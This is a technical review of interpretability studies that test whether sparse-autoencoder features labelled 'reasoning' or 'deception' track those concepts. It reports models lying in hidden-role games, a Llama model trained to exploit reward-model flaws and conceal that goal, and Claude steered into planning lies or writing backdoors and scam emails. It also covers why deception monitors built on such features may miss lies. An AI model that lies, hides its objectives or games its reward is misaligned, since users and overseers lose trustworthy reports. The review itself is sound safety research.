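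The candidates were not very good detectors of reasoning to begin with. In one configuration, the team ranked features by how often each was more active on a random reasoning excerpt than on a random excerpt of other text, and the top 100 averaged only two times in three. The two collections also produced mostly different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, they shared between 11 and 32 of the top 100 features.

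For each candidate, Ma and colleagues then found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted three of them into excerpts from The Pile. They put the tokens at the start, spread them through the text or replaced existing words with them. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. They again measured the change in activation with Cohen's $d$ and classified each feature by whichever of the eight methods had the strongest effect. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

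| Model | Candidates with at least a small response | Candidates with a large response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Llama 8B) | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

In the 14 main configurations (the first three rows), 45% to 90% of candidates responded to inserted tokens, which is the paper's headline figure. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. The headline figure includes small responses, which are weak evidence against a label. A feature that really represented reasoning might respond slightly to "let us consider", because the phrase makes reasoning more likely to follow. Large responses are harder to explain this way, and there were very few of them in the Gemma 2 models.

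Keeping the strongest of eight methods makes a positive result more likely, though with 500 excerpts on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2. A bigger weakness is that the team did not insert random words as a control. They compared the edited excerpts only with unedited ones, so some of the change may come simply from disrupting the text.

The size of the response also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the mean of 558 on real reasoning. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the median of 144 on real reasoning.

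### Counterexamples written by a language model

A feature that ignores inserted words may still respond to a broader stylistic pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, look for counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration. Gemini received each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating excerpts, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be responding to. It then wrote five texts that followed the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five rewordings of the feature's top excerpts that kept the meaning but changed the style.

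The thresholds depended on $A$, the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning excerpts. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above $0.5A$. A reworded excerpt counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below $0.05A$. Gemini repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had at least three counterexamples of each kind, and then judged whether the feature was genuine.

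None of the 248 features analysed in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 117 from the other three models. Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B, a typical example, was strongly active on arithmetic that began "First, I need to", and just as active on text about someone wiping a table after dinner that began the same way. When Gemini reworded a problem about sharing nine cookies among three friends to leave out the phrase, the feature hardly responded.

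Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on the top three features for mathematics in Gemma 3 12B. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Only one feature produced minimal changes in the scores, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal overall. Another reduced the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A score that low suggests that steering disrupted the model's output in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the features have a role in reasoning.

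### Objections to the counterexample test

A feature can fail this test and still be useful. If reasoning accounts for two thirds of a feature's response and stock phrases for the rest, Gemini should be able to find both texts without reasoning that activate the feature and texts with reasoning that don't. Ma and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such mixed features, or a representation of reasoning spread over many features. They reject the claim that any of these features responds only to reasoning.

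Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one text meant to contain no reasoning, a speaker works out whether a car's tyres need air and which one looks low, which many readers would call reasoning. Several of the rewordings turn a person thinking aloud into an impersonal explanation, and a feature for deliberation could reasonably be inactive on those. Gemini wrote the texts and judged the features, and the paper does not mention human readers checking whether the texts contained reasoning.

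The stopping rule is also open to objection, because someone who keeps looking until they have three counterexamples of each kind will eventually find them for almost any feature. Suppose a feature goes wrong on 10% of Gemini's attempts in each direction, and that the attempts are independent. Ten rounds give 50 attempts in each direction, and the chance of finding at least three counterexamples of each kind is about 79%, so the feature would usually fail despite being right nine times out of ten.

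The actual searches were much shorter, however. In the paper's count of 153 features, 75% needed no more than two rounds, or ten attempts each way. A feature with a 10% error rate would have only a 0.5% chance of failing that quickly. Most of the features must have gone wrong on far more than 10% of the texts Gemini wrote, although these were designed to fool them.

The most serious gap is that the paper has no positive control, meaning a feature known to be genuine that the team could put through the same procedure. Let $g$ be the share of genuine features among those tested and $s$ the chance that a genuine feature passes. If the features are independent, the chance that all 248 fail is

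$$(1-gs)^{248}$$

which drops below 5% once $gs$ is more than about 1.2%. If genuine features always pass, then, hardly any of the 248 can be genuine. If only one in twenty would pass, up to 24% could be. Without a control, nobody knows $s$.

A suitable control would be a feature whose label few people dispute, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Gemini would try to write descriptions of the bridge that leave the feature inactive, and texts about other things that activate it. If it succeeded as easily as it did with the reasoning features, the failure of all 248 of those features would be very weak evidence against their labels.

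### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to stock phrases. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a cue that is the same in all reasoning, such as the token "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spreads evenly over $n$ further directions and has an expected squared length of 1. The SAE in the model has one feature for each of the $n+1$ directions, all at right angles to one another, so it could reconstruct $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty. With the penalty, it chooses the activations $\mathbf{z}$ that minimise

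$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the feature directions. Because the directions are at right angles, each one can be treated separately. The penalty shrinks the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along each direction by $\lambda/2$, and any component smaller than that becomes zero.

If $a=1$, $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, every component shrinks by 0.25. The cue has a single component of size 1, which shrinks to 0.75. The varied part has the same overall size but is divided among $n$ components of typical size $1/\sqrt n$. When $n=16$, the typical size is 0.25 and about two thirds of the components become zero. When $n=100$, the typical size is 0.1 and about 99% become zero.

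The theorem puts an upper bound on the share of the varied part's squared length (its energy) that the SAE retains:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{z}_{\text{varied}}\rVert_2^2\right]}{b^2}\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt n}{2b}$$

The bound is 48% with 16 directions ($u=1$) and 1.4% with 100 ($u=2.5$). An exact formula in the proof gives lower values, about 15% and 0.24%. The cue retains 56% of its energy ($0.75^2$) however many directions the rest is spread over. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active instead of penalising activity.

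The result assumes that the cue is the only thing all cases of reasoning have in common. If a language model had a direction shared by every case of reasoning, or of deception, whatever the wording, sparsity would preserve it as well as it preserves the cue. The theorem gives a reason to suspect that a "deception" feature responds to words if lies share no direction in the language model, but it doesn't show whether they do. Real SAEs also learn their directions, and could learn one for a combination that occurs often. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

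### Absorption and other missed cases

The sparsity penalty can also make a feature miss cases that plainly fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is certain. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B appeared to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

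This happens because "short" always starts with S, so the feature for "short" can also represent the first letter. Suppose the model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, both at activation 1, the sparsity penalty for the word "short" is $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature's direction is instead the sum of the two, its length is $\sqrt2$ and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$, with an equally good reconstruction. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "short" feature absorbs the general concept, leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word.

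The team confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present.

One experiment tested which feature Gemma relied on to spell "short". Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After the component along a linear probe for "starts with S" was removed from that feature, zeroing what remained no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore carrying the information about the first letter.

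Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and was more frequent in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over. They warn that absorption makes features unreliable for tracking behaviour such as deception. A general deception feature could be inactive on phishing emails because the SAE has a separate feature for phishing. They are extrapolating from a first-letter spelling task, which *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses to measure absorption, and the rates for deception may be quite different.

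To find such misses, researchers have to supply new texts that should activate the feature. Tian and colleagues did this by having a language model imitate a feature's own examples. They found an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. The lower sensitivity of larger SAEs is a problem for safety work, because larger SAEs are also more likely to contain a feature for something rare. They give the example of a "harmful requests" feature that is active on only some harmful requests. Someone who studies it learns how the model handles those requests, and may wrongly conclude that the model handles other harmful requests the same way.

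In their preliminary tests, the language model's new texts activated a feature less often when the prompt included the feature's automatic description along with the examples than when it included only the examples. Judging from samples, they think many descriptions were too general.

Paraphrases test more directly whether a feature depends on wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. It uses TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input. In GPT-2, features that were active on at least half of inputs nearly always stayed active on the paraphrase. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity was 0.645 with $k=32$ and 0.497 with $k=128$. The number of features in the dictionary made little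 difference.

They trace these losses to the ranking. A feature that barely makes the top $k$ can drop out when rewording shifts the scores slightly. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. Changing the training objective to protect features near the cutoff raised the sensitivity of rarer features by almost nine percentage points.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the number of active features. At a given dictionary size, their SAEs were more sensitive on average when more features were active. The two studies used different models and different kinds of new text, and averaged over different sets of features, so it is still unclear how to train an SAE for sensitivity. Neither study covers very rare features. The invented "deception" feature from the worked example, active on one token in a thousand, would be too rare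 to count in Huang, Jiang and colleagues' averages.

Features can even drop out after edits unrelated to their labels. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and compared the features active on the noun before and after. They report that the active features changed much more than people would judge the concept to have changed, whereas one would expect "yellow shovel" to keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". A label is therefore not necessarily wrong when its feature is inactive on a paraphrase, and one also has to know how often the feature drops out after harmless edits. Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out that some features may also respond to wording because of how the data was designed, in which case a paraphrase should switch them off.

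### A matched test for a "deception" feature

Studies of deception often choose features by methods that don't show whether the features respond to deception or to particular words. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) ranks features in Llama 3.1 8B by the difference in mean activation between truthful and deceptive instructions, the same kind of comparison that produced the "reasoning" candidates. The two instructions necessarily differ in wording, so the ranking alone can't rule out that a top feature responds to the instruction rather than the deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) searches feature labels for keywords such as "deception" and "dishonesty", so its selection depends on the labels being accurate.

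*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists features from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. One feature, from layer 5, is labelled "deception and perception". These words have little meaning in common, but both end in "-ception", so the feature may well respond to a string of letters, like the "coffee" feature that was active on "coffin". Several others from layers 3 and 4 are labelled "reveal" or "revealed". Ma and colleagues avoided early layers in their study because these mostly process individual words. The transcoder study tested its features by steering, which does not show which inputs activate them.

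The same question arises for refusal. Ma and colleagues cite work in which SAE features predict and influence refusals, and note that these features also correlate with particular refusal phrases.

A direct test would use all four combinations of deception and its typical words. The texts below are illustrations.

| | With words such as "lie" or "trick" | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deceives | A mechanic lies to a customer and tricks her into paying for new brakes. | A mechanic who has not looked at the brakes tells the customer that he has tested them. |
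| Nobody deceives | The dog likes to lie by the fire and has learned a new trick. | A mechanic who has just finished with the brakes tells the customer that he has tested them. |

The two texts in the right-hand column are the most useful pair because they end with the same words, and only the earlier part of the sentence determines whether those words are a lie. A researcher can compare the feature's activation on the shared ending, where the current token cannot explain any difference. If the feature is equally inactive on both, the model may have failed to detect the lie. Asking the model whether the mechanic is being honest would help rule this out.

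The left-hand column requires a decision about what the label means. The dog text is an easy case because it uses "lie" and "trick" in other senses. A dictionary entry for "lie", or a sentence about a woman who has never told one, is harder because it is about deception but nobody in it deceives anyone. Such texts fit the label if "deception" describes the topic of a text, but count against it if the label means that someone is deceiving. The researcher should choose one meaning before measuring anything, because otherwise any result can be interpreted as support for the label.

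The weaknesses of the reasoning study suggest further precautions. The researcher should fix the number of texts and the activation threshold in advance and report how often the feature is active in each group, instead of stopping after a few counterexamples. With 100 texts per group, the standard error of each rate is at most five percentage points. The researcher should also insert words unrelated to deception into some texts, to measure the effect of the editing itself, and run the same test on at least one feature with an undisputed label.

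Because of absorption, the lies should also be of many kinds, including fraud, phishing, flattery and false reports about one's own work. A feature that is active only on fraud needs a narrower label. When a "deception" feature stays inactive while a model lies, breaking down the results by type of lie would help show whether the label is wrong or the SAE represents that kind of lie with another feature.

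## Recording deception-labelled features while a model lies

A deception-labelled feature could pass every test on written texts and still be inactive when the model itself lies. Researchers can check this by recording the model's features while it lies, which requires a situation in which it lies predictably. Games in which some players win by hiding their role are an easy way to create one.

### A game that rewards lying

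*The Secret Agenda*, by Caleb DeLeeuw and three other independent researchers, adapts the board game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win immediately if the players elect the Fascist Leader president. The model reads a prewritten transcript that assigns it the role of Fascist Leader, then takes over in the sixth round as the leading candidate. Two players demand to know whether it is Liberal or Fascist, and one of them adds that silence will count as an admission. Lying in speeches is illegal, but nobody enforces the law, and the new president can pardon offenders.

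The team tested 38 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen, and every one lied about its role at least once. All six models tested with the factions renamed "Snails" and "Slugs" also lied. Some reasoning models planned the lie openly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included "since the system can't verify, you can lie".

The rates of lying are much less certain. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the paper gives no error bars. If a model lies in all $n$ of its trials, the lower 95% confidence bound on its true rate is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 22% for two trials and 90% for thirty. The lowest reported rate is Grok 3's 20%, from two lies in ten trials. That figure is doubtful because, according to a caption elsewhere in the paper, only two of ten Grok trials remained after the team lost access to an account.

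For recording features, a steady supply of lies matters more than exact rates of lying. However, the prompt opens with instructions to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and the team accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. The person who wrote the prompt knows the model's role, so the model misleads only fictional players and might treat the speech as acting. The full prompt also contains a sample turn with the words "You are Player C, a Liberal" before the transcript assigns the real role, so a weaker model that calls itself a Liberal may be confused rather than lying.

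### Dormant features in Gemma

The team looked up features with deception-related labels in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active when Gemma lied. Four others were inactive in most of the examples: features 1741 ("falsehoods in political speech"), 10248 (misinformation in the news), 14971 (deception and betrayal) and 6442 (deception and manipulation). These four were also mostly inactive when Gemma read selected transcripts from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of an insider tip from its managers.

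A false campaign speech is close to a typical example of "falsehoods in political speech", so the result is striking if it is right. But the paper does not give activation values, the number of transcripts or the tokens where the team recorded the features. It also does not compare the lies with honest speeches from the same game, so feature 5665 could be responding to any text about secret roles.

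An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which may refer only to the keyword search that found them. It also says that the team took feature numbers from one set of Gemma SAEs and used "the IT version" (for the instruction-tuned model) in later tests. Separately trained SAEs number their features independently, so if the team looked up numbers from one SAE in another, the labels would not apply to the features they recorded. The paper does not give enough detail to rule this out.

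### Steering the lie in Llama

The team used Goodfire's online dashboard to adjust more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B while the model played the Snails and Slugs version. The features had labels about deception, scheming, concealment, identity and similar topics. Settings ran from −1, which the paper describes as complete suppression, to +1. Llama, as leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. The team could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting the feature "Bananas and banana-related concepts", so the tool worked for at least one simple topic.

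The appendix lists three exceptions:

- Fully suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text badly incoherent.
- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.

The last exception deserves more weight than it gets in the paper. Turning up a deception feature can't make a model lie much more if it already lies almost every time. The honest prompts left room for an increase, and one feature did produce lies on them. Suppression has a similar problem, because switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. According to the paper's conclusion, deception features were seldom active in Llama too.

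But the dashboard may have done more than switch features off. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, describe Goodfire's steering as adding a scaled version of the feature, so a negative setting could affect the model even when the feature is inactive. They used settings between −0.6 and +0.6, the range reported as most stable, and found that a feature with the same "tactical deception" label changed Llama's answers about consciousness. The feature therefore probably does affect the model's output in some contexts, and the more extreme settings in the game may explain some of the incoherent text.

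*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a similar failure in another hidden-role game, where "impostors" try to kill "crewmates" without being caught. When the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features, the impostors either carried on as normal or began to hallucinate. Yet *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering the same model's impostors with an honesty vector raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to 95%. Steering can evidently change Llama's behaviour in such games, so the failures may be due more to the features, or to how the researchers applied them, than to the model.

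The dashboard may also have lacked some relevant features. Goodfire removed features associated with malicious behaviour before releasing the tool, according to its *Our approach to safety*. A February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* says the demo interface and API are deprecated. Anyone repeating the experiment can still download the SAE, but the team describe its features as unlabelled.

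### The insider-trading prompts

*The Secret Agenda* also reports a positive result for features chosen without regard to their labels. The team wrote 149 prompts that gave a simulated stockbroker the chance to trade on an insider tip. They sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into those that executed a trade, those that found a trade without executing it, and all others, which they counted as refusals. They ranked features by the difference in mean activation between trades and refusals. In plots that place similar responses close together, trades and refusals formed separate clusters.

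In the SAE for a smaller Llama model, the most discriminating features were labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". If these labels are roughly right, the features could separate the groups without representing anything about honesty. A response that executes a trade has to specify how many shares to buy, while a refusal is more likely to discuss the rules. Trading on a tip is also different from lying about it, and a response that made the trade and openly reported the tip would still count as a trade. A better test would compare reports of the same trade that admit the tip with ones that hide it.

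### Why a "deception" feature might stay inactive

If the features really were dormant in Gemma, it may be because they respond to text about deception and not to the act of deceiving. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two features in Goodfire's SAE that illustrate the difference. They measured how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen impostor example scores higher than a randomly chosen crewmate example, where 0.5 is chance. The two labels give no reason to expect opposite results, but "Acts of deception and dishonesty" scored 0.851 and "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, meaning that the second feature was usually more active for the crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond when someone analyses deception. That would fit the game, since crewmates spend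 much of it working out who is lying.

However, this comparison is between roles, and each player's prompt states its role, so a feature could separate impostors from crewmates by responding to the prompt alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of 6,464 statements from the same game that could help distinguish lying from role, because it includes impostors who tell the truth and crewmates who lie. Crewmates rarely lie on their own, so the researchers had models replay the situation with an added instruction to state a specific falsehood.

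The full Secret Agenda prompt allows another check because it calls the game one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and discusses lying at length. A feature for text about deception should be active on the prompt, even if it is inactive on the speech that follows. If it was inactive on both, this explanation fails.

A second possibility is that the labels hold only in some kinds of text. The Gemma labels mention news and political speech, which suggests that their top examples came from articles and web pages. If so, the labels may not hold for an assistant's turn in a chat. This explanation is less convincing for Goodfire's Llama features, because several of their labels begin with "The assistant", as in "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The texts used to label them probably included conversations.

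The feature may also detect other lies but miss this kind, for instance because a narrower feature has absorbed it. Feature 5665 could be that narrower feature, since a player with a hidden role is keeping a secret. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, "deception" means withholding a code word because the prompt says to keep it hidden. The two features with the most influence were "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", which describe that task better than "deception" does.

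Finally, the model may have no single feature for deception. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) combined 1,598 features with deception-related labels in one classifier, which caught most lies with false alarms on 0.1% of honest responses, but catching more than 99% of lies raised the false alarm rate above 10%. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that SAE features from Gemma 2 27B, taken together, separated deceptive from honest responses about as well as the raw activations. An SAE can therefore retain information about lying even if no single feature fits the label. However, a classifier trained on examples of lies can succeed even when the feature labels are wrong, so a classifier using 1,598 randomly chosen features would be a useful comparison.

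Lying could also show up as the inactivity of a feature. In *Among Us*, the feature that best separated the roles was "The assistant should promote and embody honesty", with an AUROC of 0.967. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* reports a feature midway through the model that was active almost exclusively when the instructions were truthful. A search for only deception labels could miss features like these.

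These explanations predict different results, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to text about deception | Compare a player's lie with an honest player's accusation of lying | Active on the accusation only |
| The label holds only in certain kinds of text | Present the same lie in a news story and in a chat | Active on the news story only |
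| The feature misses some lies | Record every feature on many kinds of lie | Active on other lies, with a narrower feature active on this one |
| The model treats the speech as acting | Record a lie told outside a game | Active outside the game only |
| The model has no single deception feature | Find features that separate lies from honest statements and test them on new data | Only a combination of features works |

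### Starting from behaviour

The last test in the table reverses the usual order. The researcher records all the features on honest and dishonest responses, keeps those that differ between the two, and only then works out what they respond to. This can find features that nobody would have thought to search for, but with so many features, some will differ by chance. If a researcher tests 65,536 features unrelated to lying and counts any with $p<0.05$ as a discovery, about 3,277 will pass.

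The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. The probability of even one false discovery is then at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\alpha}{m}=\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and 65,536 features, each feature needs a $p$-value below about $7.6\times10^{-7}$.

In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend, an independent researcher, follows up an earlier forum study that used this correction. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to hide this objective. The data consisted of 3,573 pairs of responses. Each pair answered a single prompt, with one response concealing the objective and the other confessing it. Hoffend ran each response through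 the model without the prompt, averaged the layer 50 activations over all the response's tokens and passed the average through the SAE.

Forty-three features were significantly more active on the concealing responses after the correction. One of the five the study lists, feature 4028, has a $p$-value of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, which does not meet the threshold. Only 54 features had $p$-values below 0.001, whereas chance alone would produce about 66 if every feature were sometimes active. Most features were therefore probably inactive on every response, which would make the correction stricter than necessary.

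Hoffend ran three controls. The concealment features showed no difference on a separate dataset about exploiting the reward model, which involved no concealment. Including the whole conversation also removed the effect. In the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective, the difference disappeared for feature 33404, fell by about half for feature 53054, and grew for feature 57634. The last two features must therefore respond at least partly to how the responses are worded.

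In its top examples, feature 6725 was active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 on praise for the question followed by a change of subject. Hoffend calls these descriptions shorthand for correlations and makes no causal claim. A search for the word "deception" would probably have missed both features. But neither is specific to deception, since an honest assistant also uses such phrases.

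The averaging could hide other features. Suppose the encoder's value for a feature, before negative values become zero, is 10 on one token and −1 on the other 99. The feature is active on that one token, but the average is −0.89, so the SAE would show it as inactive on the response. Hoffend acknowledges this risk and also acknowledges that the tests ignored the pairing of the responses.

The follow-up tracked four features through three more stages of training. The table shows how much more active each feature was on concealing responses than on confessing ones.

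| Feature | Original Llama | After reading about the reward model's flaws | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praise and deflection) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

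Hoffend concludes that the deflection features emerge only after the final stage, in which the model learned to resist questioning. This fits feature 6725 fairly well. Feature 53054 already showed half its final difference in the original model, so its difference disappeared and then came back. The response pairs also appear to be training data from the final stage, with concealment as the preferred answer, so new responses would be a fairer test. Still, the responses were the same throughout, so the changes must come from the model. A monitor built on feature 33404 after the first stage would have had a much weaker signal after the second.

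### Controlling false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, so it can discard many real features. A researcher looking for candidates to study further may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false positives. Enkhbayar (2025) does this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* using knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that serve as controls.

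The method constructs a knockoff for each feature, with the same pattern of correlations to the other features but without using the labels of the texts. Enkhbayar then trains one classifier on the features and their knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff, the feature's score is

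$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature that adds no information about the label is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the false discovery rate at or below $q$, the method selects features with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

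$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{N_+(t)}\le q$$

Here $N_+(t)$ is the number of features that score $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ is the number that score $-t$ or lower.

Enkhbayar tested the method on 4,096 positive and negative film reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model. With $q=0.1$, the method selected 129 of the 512 features examined. The formula allows this only if at most 11 features had equally strong negative scores.

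A feature can miss the cutoff because the test was too weak to detect it or because other features carry the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features represent noise or spurious correlations is too strong. The guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates them with a normal distribution, which is a poor match for SAE features that are zero most of the time. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which would probably exclude a rare "deception" feature.

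Both corrections deal only with chance differences. The feature for "As an AI language model" could pass either one, because the concealing responses contain more of that phrasing. To find out whether the feature also responds to concealment, a researcher would need concealing responses without the phrase and confessions with it.

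## Steering a labelled feature

Steering is the usual test of whether a feature helps to produce a model's lie, because recording the feature's activation while the model lies does not show this.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

All the usual methods move the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ along the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\Delta\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The interventions differ in the size of the step $\Delta$. In the table, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's normal activation, $m_i$ is its maximum in a reference corpus, and the experimenter chooses $\alpha$ or $c$. The last column gives the expected result if a "deception" feature drives deception.

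| Method | Step $\Delta$ | Activation afterwards | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | $\alpha m_i$ | Higher than normal by $\alpha m_i$ | Honest answers become deceptive |
| Clamping | $c-f_i(\mathbf{x})$ | $c$ on every token | Honest answers become deceptive if $c$ is high |
| Ablating | $-f_i(\mathbf{x})$ | Zero | Deceptive answers become honest if the feature was active, and nothing changes if it was not |

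Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, steer by adding. Templeton and colleagues instead split $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, clamped one feature in the reconstruction, and put the error back. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, added to the feature's activation but left out the error, which can change the model's behaviour even at a steering strength of zero.

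Subtracting a feature's direction, or clamping the feature below zero, goes further than switching it off. The encoder never outputs a negative activation, so the texts used to label a feature don't show what the opposite direction represents. A "deception" label, for example, is not evidence that the opposite direction represents honesty.

Activation evidence does not establish any of the expected results in the table. Let $L$ be the model's preference for one next token over another. For a small step, the change in $L$ is approximately

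$$\Delta L\approx\Delta\,(\nabla L\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ measures how strongly the later layers respond to a change in each direction. Top-activating examples, and recordings made while a model lies, show how large $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is. They leave open whether $\nabla L\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ is positive, negative or zero. It also varies from prompt to prompt, and for large steps the approximation no longer holds.

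Templeton and colleagues tested how well a feature's activation predicts its effect by ablating every active feature, one at a time, on two prompts. The correlation with the effect of ablation was only 0.12 for activation, but about 0.81 for the estimate from the formula above, which they call attribution. On one prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the California feature had one of the five largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked 97th by activation. Two prompts are very few, and Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked. The comparison is also between different features, so it does not contradict their argument that a given feature matters most when it is strongly active.

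### Steering Claude's safety features

The best-known evidence that safety labels can predict the effects of steering comes from "Scaling Monosemanticity". When Templeton and colleagues clamped the "secrecy or discreetness" feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. Clamping a feature for backdoors in code made Claude write a backdoor. Clamping one for scam emails could make it write a scam email, which its training normally prevents.

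*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes using steering to correct an untruth. When researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it normally claimed to have done so, although a language model cannot forget a word that is still in its context. A feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active just before the claim. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

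The honesty feature had the effect its label suggests. The "internal conflicts and dilemmas" feature had the same effect, which nobody would have expected from its label, especially since the feature was already active before the false claim. Perhaps people who describe a dilemma tend to mention what they were holding back, but the paper does not test any explanation. Claude may also have made the false claim to play along with an impossible request, which would be milder than the deception that worries safety researchers.

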